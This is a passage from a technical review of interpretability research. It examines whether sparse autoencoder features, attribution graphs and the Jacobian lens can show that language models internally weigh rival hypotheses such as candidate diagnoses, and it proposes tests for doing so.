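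The result of zero out of 248 is weaker than it sounds, because the procedure searches for exceptions. A feature that tracked reasoning correctly in 95% of texts could still fail if Gemini found a few of the remaining 5%. The tests are good evidence that these features are not exact detectors of reasoning, but they don't measure how much information about reasoning the features carry. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this information could be spread over many features. Their tests also concern when a feature is active. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) distinguishes this from what the feature contributes to the output.

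The SAEs that Ma and colleagues tested included one trained by Galichin and colleagues. In that SAE, 77% and 59% of the candidate features on the two datasets responded to inserted tokens, and none of the 40 others that Ma and colleagues examined passed the rewording stage. But they had selected these candidates by comparing reasoning with ordinary text, so they did not specifically test Galichin and colleagues' 46 features. Those 46 may be even more suspect, because Galichin and colleagues selected them for being active near particular words.

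Rewording is also a useful way to test a hypothesis feature. If a model infers an embolism from chest pain and a swollen calf, the embolism feature should be active even when the word "embolism" does not appear, as the preeclampsia features were in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### A feature for changing course without "wait"

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond to this criticism by training an SAE to reconstruct activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens. They did this because an SAE that reconstructs one token at a time has to use some of its few active features to represent exact wording. The word "wait", for example, is an unreliable sign of a change of course. It appears on a sign asking visitors to wait at the entrance, but a passage about a traveller who finds a road closed and turns back to try another may never use it.

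They used Qwen3.5-9B-Base and looked in each SAE for a feature that detects backtracking, meaning the revision of an earlier plan or step. When they removed the verbal cues from test passages but kept the backtracking, the passage-level feature still detected 66% of the passages, while the features from two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. On the original passages, one of the token-level SAEs did best overall.

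So the model's activations contain a signal for backtracking that doesn't depend on the usual words, and part of the earlier failure came from the SAEs. But the passage-level feature detects backtracking in text the model reads, and the process may differ when a model revises its own answer. Averaging also discards the order of the tokens, so this kind of SAE cannot show that two features were active at the same token. If features for heart attack and embolism were both active in a passage average, the model could have considered the diseases one after the other.

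### Comparing base and reasoning models

Researchers can also look for a weighing of alternatives by studying what changes inside a model when it learns to write them. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) trained crosscoders on Qwen models and on versions of them that DeepSeek had trained to reason. They identified features for "alternative reasoning" by their frequent activity on the word "Alternatively". Removing these features clearly lowered the logit for that word in the reasoning model and hardly changed it in the base model. This shows that the features influence the word, which is unsurprising because they were chosen for their activity on it, but it doesn't show that the model held an alternative internally.

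In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied the token just before "wait" in the same Llama reasoning model that Galichin and colleagues used. They used a crosscoder to find the 50 features that most increased the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most decreased it. When amplified, many of the features that increased it produced only strings of "wait wait wait", while some that decreased it had effects such as making the model return to its first approach or wrap up its answer.

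These steering examples all come from one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. On another 100 math problems, amplifying each of four features made the reasoning 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy stayed close to its original 81% with three of the features and fell to 61% with the fourth. The features evidently affect how the reasoning proceeds, but none represents a particular answer, such as a specific set of primes.

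In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of a written change of mind. They trained transcoders to approximate only the difference between the MLPs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and those of its reasoning version. About 8% of the features they sampled related to reasoning behaviour, and most of the rest related to technical subjects or ordinary language.

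In one example, the model gets the correct answer to a competition problem, 70, and its most likely next word is "Wait". Hu and colleagues built an attribution graph to find out why. The main contributors were features that promote words of hesitation. The input to these features came from other features that are active only on the prompt's formatting, and from the token embeddings (the vectors the model starts from). The graph contained no features for checking the answer or for uncertainty, and the "70" itself had hardly any influence. Other graphs for "Wait" looked similar.

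Removing the 5,623 features of these two types shortened the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Accuracy stayed about the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, AIME 2025. Suppressing the same features in the actual reasoning model also shortened responses and slightly reduced accuracy.

Much of this model's written hesitation therefore seems to contribute little to its answers. The graph is weaker evidence that the model did not compare answers, because it shows only features that reasoning training added to the MLPs. A comparison that the base model could already make would not appear as a feature. Hu and colleagues also leave changes in attention unexplained, and the evidence comes from one small model that learned to reason by imitating a larger one.

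Studies of training support the view that words such as "wait" are separable from the reasoning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) reports on 18 runs of reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) that started from models that didn't write "wait". In 17 of them, accuracy rose while the word stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in some of a model's training data, and "chicken" then prompted the model to reason.

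A model can also change its leading answer without writing anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that do their intermediate steps in vectors instead of text. In 32% of cases, one answer led for at least three steps before another overtook it and became the final answer. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the others. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, as if the model had first followed a superficial resemblance. But the measure tracks only the leading answer, so it can't show whether the model held both candidates throughout or replaced one with the other.

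### What the written record can and cannot show

Researchers can also study the text that models write. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 27 sets of abductive problems. In one set, the model must identify the group behind a cyberattack. The model can't choose its evidence, which arrives in four to six instalments, and it names a single group after each one. The models rarely revised their first hypothesis.

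A single name reveals very little about how probable a model finds the other candidates, so repeating the first answer is only weak evidence that the model failed to keep track of alternatives. Suppose a model gives group A a probability of 70% and group B 20% after the first instalment, and 45% and 40% after the fourth. A's lead has fallen from 50 points to 5, yet the model answers "A" both times. Repeating the first answer is also correct whenever the early evidence was enough to identify the group. The models' input also included their earlier answers, which may have made repetition more likely.

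Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' own reasoning for this task, or set it to a minimum in the one model where it could not be switched off, so there was no written weighing of alternatives to examine. For other tasks, they collected written reasoning and had another model rate how thoroughly it compared hypotheses. They treat these ratings as descriptions of the text, not of the computation behind it. Within a dataset, longer reasoning tended to go with lower accuracy, though this may be because models write more on harder cases.

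In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) tested whether models' written reasoning follows a similar pattern of questions and distinctions for similar cases, as experienced doctors' reasoning is thought to. Five models diagnosed 50 difficult published cases under three sets of instructions, producing 750 texts. GPT-5.4 turned each text into a graph of findings, diagnoses and the links between them, and Patel scored the similarity between graphs from 0 to 1.

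Graphs for clinically similar cases had an average similarity of 0.475, compared with 0.472 for dissimilar cases. Two models' graphs for the same case were about as similar when both diagnoses were right (0.488) as when both were wrong (0.484). The models could therefore reach correct diagnoses without any consistent structure in what they wrote. When asked to reflect on each diagnosis, they wrote a third more analysis of distinguishing findings but were no more consistent between cases.

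The measure is crude, however, because about 89% of the similarity score came from general properties of the graphs' shape, which hardly varied between cases. When Patel used only the clinical content, similar cases overlapped slightly more than dissimilar ones, but both overlaps were close to zero, and even two graphs extracted from the same text scored only 0.43. Patel concludes that the graphs contain no detectable diagnostic pattern, but doesn't claim that the models lack one.

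Even a perfect measure of the text would not show whether a model holds several diagnoses at once internally. A model could have the same two disease features active in two similar cases but mention both diseases in one text and only one disease in the other, especially since these models chose their words partly at random. It could also write the same careful comparison in both cases after settling on a diagnosis in the first sentence.

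### Settling on an answer before stating it

Finding out when a model settles requires measuring its preference while it is still writing. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, did this for yes-or-no questions. They had Qwen3-4B-Instruct decide, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and give its verdict at the end of a five-line response. At every token before the verdict, they calculated how probable each answer would be if the model had to state it there:

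δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A δ of 2 means that "yes" has about 88% of the probability shared by the two answers. The researchers count the model as committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, provided δ doesn't then switch sides before the verdict. Commitment can therefore be identified only in hindsight.

On the sums, the model committed to an answer an average of 17 to 20 tokens before the answer became readable, in responses where the verdict came after 41 to 54 tokens. When asked whether one sum was larger than another, it committed 31 tokens ahead, out of about 37, so it typically settled almost as soon as it began to write. It got only 84% of these questions right, and in eight of the wrong responses it had committed to the wrong answer in advance, so the measure tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

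By this measure, reasoning the model writes after that point comes too late to change its preference. *Oops, Wait* (2026) applies a similar idea to the word "wait", checking whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. A "wait" before the jump typically introduces a new line of thought, while one after it usually introduces a check of an answer the model has already reached. The model may therefore write "wait" whether or not it is really reconsidering its answer.

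Zhang and colleagues caution that δ depends on the exact phrases chosen for each answer and does not measure belief in general. Changing the activations could shift δ without reliably changing the answer the model then wrote. Because δ is a difference, a value near zero could mean that the model is weighing both answers or that it has not yet computed either.

The method would be more informative with two diagnoses in place of "yes" and "no". Researchers could track the log-odds of heart attack versus pulmonary embolism through a model's written reasoning and record the activity of the features for both diseases at every token. If the embolism feature became active only when the model wrote "pulmonary embolism", and the log-odds did not change, the alternative would exist mainly in the text. If the feature was active earlier, and the log-odds moved as the model worked through the evidence,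 the text would reflect a comparison the model was actually making.

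## When does a feature deserve to be called a hypothesis?

Tracking features for heart attack and embolism token by token would only reveal a comparison if those features represent hypotheses about the patient. A label with the name of a disease doesn't guarantee that. Take a single feature labelled "preeclampsia", and suppose it is active when a model reads about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure. Its activity could mean at least five things:

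- The text is about preeclampsia, or about complications of pregnancy in general.
- The text mentions symptoms that often appear near the word "preeclampsia".
- The model is treating preeclampsia as a possible explanation of the symptoms.
- The model has settled on preeclampsia.
- The model is about to write certain words, such as "proteinuria".

Only a feature that represents a possible explanation would belong in a differential diagnosis. But suppressing a feature of any of these kinds could change what the model writes, so the suppression experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not distinguish between them.

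### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) separates concepts from propositions, and propositions from the attitudes someone can take to them. Preeclampsia is a concept, while "This woman has preeclampsia" is a proposition, which combines concepts into something true or false. A doctor can believe that proposition, fear it, give it a probability, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, but which could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

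To hold a candidate diagnosis, a doctor needs the concept of the disease, a proposition that connects it to the patient, and an attitude weaker than belief, such as a credence (a degree of belief) of 60%. This is easy to confuse with supposing that the patient has the disease. A doctor who considers preeclampsia very unlikely might still think, "If this were preeclampsia, there would probably be protein in her urine." A preeclampsia feature could likewise be active in a model that was only supposing the diagnosis.

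Chalmers considers sparse autoencoders better suited to finding concepts than propositions or attitudes. He allows that some features may represent a whole proposition, or an attitude such as uncertainty, but he rules out a separate feature for every proposition. A thousand diseases and a thousand patients would already require a million features for propositions of the form "this patient has this disease". More plausibly, a model combines a representation of the disease with something that ties it to the patient. He cites Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to match them, yielding propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Similar probes might show which disease a model has attached to which patient, though not whether it assigns the diagnosis a high probability.

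He also distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents: what information it carries about the world and how the system uses it. These roughly match the evidence and influence tests. He describes an experiment that provides both kinds. Researchers trained a model on the board game Othello and read from its activations which squares held black tiles. When they edited the activations to turn a black tile white, the model made moves that suited the edited board.

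None of this requires the model to have a mind. Chalmers proposes a broader notion of attitude, by which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a target temperature as its goal.

### A test with four prompts

Researchers could separate the five interpretations by measuring the feature on four short prompts:

1. Symptoms only: a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has nausea, slightly raised blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen.
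2. Disease named: a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has preeclampsia.
3. Disease ruled out: the symptoms are the same as in the first prompt, but tests have ruled out preeclampsia.
4. Another patient: a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant feels well, but her sister once had preeclampsia.

The symptoms need to be ambiguous, because a model might otherwise settle on preeclampsia at once. Each prompt ends with the same sentence, "The pregnant woman's doctor is deciding what to do next", which doesn't call for the name of a disease or a symptom. The researchers record the feature's activation at the last word.

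| What the feature represents | Symptoms only | Disease named | Disease ruled out | Another patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| An association with the symptoms | Active | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A hypothesis under consideration | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| A conclusion | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A push toward certain words | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

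The most informative prompt rules the disease out. It contains the word "preeclampsia" and all the symptoms, so a feature that responds to either should be at least as active as before. If the feature becomes less active, the model has probably used the information that the woman doesn't have the disease.

Changing the ending of the prompts to one such as "The disease that this passage mentions or suggests is called" would reveal a feature that pushes toward certain words, because that feature should then become active on all four prompts. A feature inactive throughout with the original ending might still represent a hypothesis, if the model works out a diagnosis only when a question requires one. The researchers should therefore also try an ending that asks what is wrong with the woman.

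A real feature may not fit neatly into one row. For example, it might represent how probable the disease is. It would then be moderately active on the symptoms, very active when the prompt names the disease, and nearly inactive on the other two prompts, so it would represent both the hypothesis and the conclusion.

A preeclampsia feature could also stay active on the third prompt because the model represents "not" separately. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) found a feature for negation in an SAE they trained on medical text. They labelled it "negation or lack of association", and it was active on statements like "the drug did not alter the cell's resting potential". If the model combines this feature with the preeclampsia feature, it may have correctly ruled out preeclampsia. In that case the combination represents the hypothesis, while the preeclampsia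 feature alone represents only a concept.

The researchers would also suppress the feature on each prompt. If it represents a current hypothesis about the patient, suppressing it should change the doctor's next step on the first prompt and make little difference on the third. A feature deserves to be called a hypothesis if it is active when symptoms suggest the disease without naming it, weakens when tests rule the disease out, stays inactive when only someone other than the patient has it, and affects what the model writes about the patient.

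Claude's preeclampsia features met two of these conditions, since they were active even though the prompt didn't name the disease, and they affected the answer. Nobody seems to have published the full test for any disease feature. The closest general tool is the automated agent in *SAGE* (2025), which proposes several rival labels for a feature and writes sentences to test each one, including some that should leave the feature inactive. These sentences are three to ten words long, so the agent would need to write much longer ones to describe a patient.

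### What the most activating texts leave out

Researchers often check a feature's label with a single experiment, amplifying or suppressing the feature to see whether the output fits. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this can be misleading. They studied a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activated it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for statements in which a model says it is only an AI.

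If the label described what the feature does, amplifying the feature should have produced more disclaimers. The researchers added the feature's direction to the residual stream at increasing strengths and asked the model about itself. The share of answers containing a disclaimer fell from 87.5% with no change to zero at the highest strength. At half that strength, the model wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar feature produced a cleaner switch from disclaimers to statements about what "we" think.

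The labels also did not indicate what several features did together. The model could still write a recipe for tomato soup when the researchers suppressed any one of three features, whose labels referred to philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed all three, the model wrote placeholders where the ingredients should have been. A strict automatic check found such placeholders in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers disturbed the activations equally strongly in random directions.

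The best defence of the original labels is that they might be accurate for ordinary activations, since these interventions push a model far outside its normal range. The highest strength was almost two-thirds of the average length of the activation vector. It is also unclear how common such switches are. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other coherent switch, but they note that the text was already breaking down at the strengths where one might have appeared. They recommend testing a feature at several strengths, alone and with related features, and comparing the results with those from random directions of matched size. Lindsey and colleagues reported the preeclampsia intervention at a single strength.

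A feature can also respond to one thing and promote another. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured both roles for about 6,800 features in two Gemma-2 models. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on that list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token on the list after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

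Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores, those in the last third mostly had high output scores, and those in between scored low on both. One feature at layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but amplifying it only made the model repeat "school", as though it were continuing from "primary". Choosing features by their output score made steering two to three times as effective.

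However, both scores depend on lists of tokens, and a feature that represents a hypothesis could easily score low on both. For example, when a model infers preeclampsia from high blood pressure and then asks about vision, the disease's name appears in neither the input nor the output. The middle layers, where token lists are least informative, may therefore be the best place to look for hypotheses.

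Liu and Deng compared features with tokens using only the weights of the model and the SAE. On average, about a quarter of the features in the Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent set of output tokens, according to thresholds that Liu and Deng chose. The others may have effects that a list of tokens can't describe, such as changing which earlier positions the next layer attends to.

Even a feature with a clear label can have different effects in different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and compared the changes in the logits. Few features had one consistent effect. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features that help with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. The effects of copying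 features were mostly scattered, as expected, since the word to be copied keeps changing.

A hypothesis could work either way. A preeclampsia feature would presumably promote similar symptoms in most patients. But a model could also have a feature for "the leading diagnosis so far", and its effect on the output would change with the patient. Someone who read the texts that activate this feature most strongly would find many different diseases and might label it "medical diagnosis", missing its role in choosing between candidates. To find such a feature, researchers would have to compare its effects across patients whose leading diagnoses differ.

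### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

The dictionary can also divide one concept among several features, a problem called feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that breaks up into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. In differential diagnosis, splitting could lead us to count one hypothesis twice. Features for "gallstones" and "inflamed gallbladder" might look like two candidates when they are parts of a single idea, that something is wrong with the gallbladder.

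Absorption is harder to notice. A general feature stays active on most relevant texts but is inactive where a more specific feature can replace it. Suppose an SAE has one feature for complications of pregnancy and another for preeclampsia. If the preeclampsia direction already includes what the two have in common, the SAE can reconstruct the activation without the general feature, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The general feature would then be inactive in a clear case of preeclampsia, and a researcher who looked only at that feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the complication.

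Researchers usually measure feature splitting and absorption with spelling, because the right answer is obvious. As *Tree SAE* (2026) explains, they select the features that best detect words beginning with a given letter, then look for words where those features miss the letter but a probe on the activations finds it. They count a feature as split if adding another feature raises the F1 score for detection by more than 0.03. O'Neill and colleagues object that first-letter tests are not useful for judging absorption in a field such as medicine.

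There are several remedies, each with a drawback or an open question. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of features, so the smaller sets must reconstruct the activation on their own, which keeps general features useful. *C²R* (2026) points out that this makes the reconstruction worse. OrtSAE penalizes features whose directions are too similar, but *C²R* argues that this addresses absorption only indirectly, and proposes penalizing redundant activations instead. For an existing dictionary, the practical remedy is to group related features into a supernode, which reduces the harm from splitting but again requires human judgement.

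SAEs with the same design and training data can also learn different features if they start from different random numbers. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features had a match in a second SAE when each dictionary had 512 features, but only 54.5% did when each had 32,768. The figure was 21% in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), which studied a small model of hospital records and calls its individual features "illustrative rather than stable".

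Transcoders, the basis of attribution graphs, have the same problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. About 9,800 of 32,000 features recurred in the second run, but only about 22,000 of a million did. In all but the largest transcoders, most of the recurring features closely matched single neurons in the model. This partly restores the case for studying neurons, which transcoders were supposed to replace. The study examined cross-layer transcoders, the kind used on Claude, only in a preliminary way.

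Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer the most reassuring answer in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature from one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but most features recurred in either nearly all or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

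The unstable features also tended to concern fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, so they are less worrying for a study of diagnosis. But they were active less often than the stable ones, so a feature for an uncommon disease, which would also rarely be active, might be unstable too. Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they weren't pure noise, but each SAE divided the region differently. If a disease hypothesis lies in such a region, researchers may find it more reliably by studying the whole region than by looking for one feature.

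Gerasimov and colleagues also built a more stable SAE by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most, with almost no loss in reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves stability within a single run by linking the encoder and decoder, which standard SAEs train independently. For a claim about one patient, it may be enough to train a second dictionary and check whether it also contains a preeclampsia feature that is active on the same prompts and has the same effect on the answer.

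### Labels written by language models

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one attribution graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. The paper automates the task with GPT-5 mini, which describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens that feature promotes or suppresses, then sorts the features into named supernodes.

They tried it on 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas, using Gemma-2-2B. It produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs. It did not find the relevant features in two others, and the last graph had no such features. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

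The method's supernodes also compared well with those made by human annotators on 15 graphs. Another language model was given a supernode's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to the supernode. It succeeded 80.8% of the time with automatic supernodes about as large as the human ones, and 66.6% of the time with the human ones. When it had to pick out texts that activated the supernode, it scored about 82% with either kind.

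These scores measure whether a description matches the features in a group. A supernode labelled "preeclampsia" could score perfectly whether its features represent a topic, a hypothesis or a conclusion. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for where in the model and the prompt a feature is active, and that its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to show how the model adds.

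They then used the method to search 1,000 graphs for unusual behaviour, and one of the two examples they present resembles a set of candidates. The prompt says that the film *La Maison en Petits Cubes* won the Academy Award for "Best", and the model continues with "Animated". Supernodes for several award categories, including animation and documentary, were active at the same time. Like the planned rhymes, these are possible next words rather than explanations. A similar search through thousands of medical prompts would be an easy way to find cases that deserve a closer look.

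*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating what a group of units responds to from what it does. It works with neurons rather than sparse features, in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, it calculates how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons with similar profiles and writes one description of each group's inputs and another of its outputs.

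Arora and colleagues scored each description by how well another model could use it to predict the real contributions. On eight groups from the Dallas question, predictions from automatic descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.774 with the true values, compared with 0.779 for an expert's descriptions. For outputs, the correlation was 0.812 with the automatic descriptions and 0.648 with the expert's. The comparison somewhat favours the automatic descriptions, because each could be picked as the best of 20 attempts.

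Describing a feature's outputs separately from its inputs would help distinguish a feature that responds to the word "preeclampsia" from one that promotes questions about vision. Researchers could also run the system on many versions of the four prompts above. If its description of the inputs to a group of neurons mentioned symptoms but not test results that ruled out the disease, the group would look more like an association than a hypothesis. Researchers would still need to test the description by changing the neurons' activations.

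### When no disease feature is active

If researchers find a feature for heart attack but none for pulmonary embolism, the model may still have represented embolism as a possible diagnosis, because the dictionary may have missed it. O'Neill and colleagues cite an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, which could name all of London's boroughs although an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. An SAE is probably at least as likely to miss a rare disease as a London borough.

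A feature can also stay inactive on text that should activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of 1,347 features that were easy to label, from a dictionary of a million for Gemma-2-2B, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who didn't know which texts were which, found the new texts that failed to activate a feature almost as similar to its usual activating texts as real examples were.

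Most of the features in that test were fairly reliable, but the researchers had to leave out about 80% of their original sample. Many of the excluded features were active too rarely to provide 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text, and the same is probably true of many disease features. Sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, so enlarging a dictionary to include rare diseases could make its features less reliable.

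Failing to find an active feature for embolism can be weak evidence that the model isn't considering it. Suppose the probability that the model is considering embolism is 50% before researchers look. If the dictionary has features for 60% of the diseases the model can represent, and each is active in 90% of the cases where it should be, researchers would see the feature in 54% of the cases where the model is considering the disease. If they don't see it, and the feature never gives a false alarm, the probability falls only to about 32%.

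The hypothesis might also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. O'Neill and colleagues reduced this part by training SAEs only on medical text, about 195,000 exam questions and other examples. On two Gemma-2 models, these SAEs explained roughly 15% to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs. A linear map from the activations also predicted a smaller share of the remaining error, which suggests that the medical SAEs had missed fewer features.

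The medical SAEs also had more clinically specific features, including one for infectious mononucleosis, while the features that the researchers list for a general-purpose SAE on the same kind of text include ones for the word "often" and for forms of the verb "get". Medical SAEs are a useful remedy, but part of the gain may come from learning the format of exam questions, which make up most of the training data. The example texts for the mononucleosis feature name the disease, so they don't show that the feature responds when a model has to infer the diagnosis from a sore throat and swollen glands.

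Researchers could check more directly by bypassing the dictionary and training a probe on the model's full activations, using cases of embolism that never mention the word. They could then apply the probe to the case in question. If it works well on other patients but does not detect embolism in this case, the absence of a feature is much stronger evidence that the model is not representing embolism. A positive result would be weaker evidence that the model is considering embolism, since a probe can pick up information that the model never uses.

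### When a feature becomes more active

A feature's activation measures how much of one direction the SAE uses to rebuild a vector, not how confident the model is in an explanation. If the preeclampsia feature has an activation of 3.0 and a gallbladder feature has 1.2, that doesn't mean the model assigns preeclampsia two and a half times the probability. An activation could increase because the prompt repeats a symptom, because the wording resembles the SAE's training texts, or because another feature that normally covers part of the same concept is inactive.

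The available measurements suggest that single features are poor gauges of confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' activations indicate that an answer is correct. Individual SAE features explained less than 6% of the variance. Linear probes did much better, separating right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models, and the useful information lay in two to eight dimensions. This is only indirect evidence about credence, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer or unsure of a correct one.

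*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measures confidence more directly. A linear probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer explained 39% of the variance in the confidence the model later stated in words, and 58% of the variance in a second, calibrated measure of confidence. The same activations predicted whether the answer was right only slightly better than chance.

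*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds directions in a model's activations that separate high from low confidence, and uses them to shift the confidence the model expresses. The answers contained no hedging words such as "maybe", so the directions did not just reflect cautious language.

Both studies concern confidence in a single answer. A model that is 60% confident in preeclampsia could give the remaining 40% to gallbladder disease or spread it over a dozen conditions, and one measure of confidence would not distinguish the two cases. A differential diagnosis needs a separate probability for each candidate.

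Researchers could test whether a particular disease feature tracks probability by writing a series of cases in which the evidence for preeclampsia gradually gets stronger. They would ask the model for a diagnosis in each case and compare the feature's activation with the probability the model gives to preeclampsia. If the two rose together in several series with different wording, the activation would be a reasonable measure of confidence for that disease. Gallbladder disease would need its own series, because the same activation in its feature could correspond to a different probability.

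## Reading unspoken candidates with the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders

Someone has to write a label for each sparse feature, and the label can be wrong. Two methods that Anthropic published in 2026 turn an activation into words without these labels. The Jacobian lens lists single words that the model is disposed to say, and a natural language autoencoder writes a short description. Nobody seems to have applied either method to rival diagnoses. The triage study used a natural language autoencoder only to see how much the answer format dominated the activations. But the papers that introduced the two methods include several cases in which a model had more than one answer or interpretation available.

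### From an activation to a list of words

Suppose researchers change the residual stream very slightly at one layer while a model reads a sentence. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones, which alters the words the model is likely to write. For small changes, a matrix called a Jacobian describes this effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculated the matrix at many positions in 1,000 texts and took the average:

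J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at the same or a later position. There is one matrix J_ℓ for each layer. To read an activation h_ℓ, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U converts it into logits, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are the readout.

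Because the lens averages over many texts, it lists words that the model is disposed to say in general. Suppose a small change in direction A raises the logit of "embolism" by 0.2 in every text, while the same change in direction B raises it by 2 in one text out of a hundred and has no effect in the others. The averages are 0.2 and 0.02, so the lens links the word mainly to A. A word can appear in the readout even if the model is not about to say it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers.

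The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model and become predictions of the next token in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the content in between a workspace, after a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once.

To test the word vectors, researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs an ant has. On 50 such two-step questions, a swap made the answer implied by the new word the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Researchers could try the same swap in the preeclampsia case.

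The vector for "spider" might also contain some of the answer "8", and swapping it would then change the answer directly. But Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer. An outside reviewer, whom Anthropic had asked for a public assessment, considered this good evidence that models store and use intermediate steps. However, when the reviewer reproduced the experiment on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two kinds of swap worked about equally well on some prompts, so the objection may still hold for those.

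### Several candidates in one readout

The workspace paper contains no differential diagnosis, and its nearest medical example is a user who has taken a painkiller. The readout includes "unsafe" and "dangerous" when the dose is 8,000 mg and "safe" when it is 1,000 mg, so each version produces a single assessment.

Rival answers do appear together when Sonnet 4.5 silently counts the characters in a line of text. At the end of a 40-character line, the readout contained "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". Only one can be right, so the others may reflect uncertainty about the count, but they may also appear just because they are similar to forty. The only swap on such counts moved all the numbers in the forties to the sixties at once, which changed one answer from 46 to 65. We therefore can't tell what any single rival number contributed.

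The paper's capacity experiments give a reason to suspect similarity. At a typical position in the workspace layers, about 25 word vectors were active above chance, but several of them can belong to one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any comma across all the workspace layers, and only one or two at a single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 on the list were present within the first few items, including words the model hadn't read yet.

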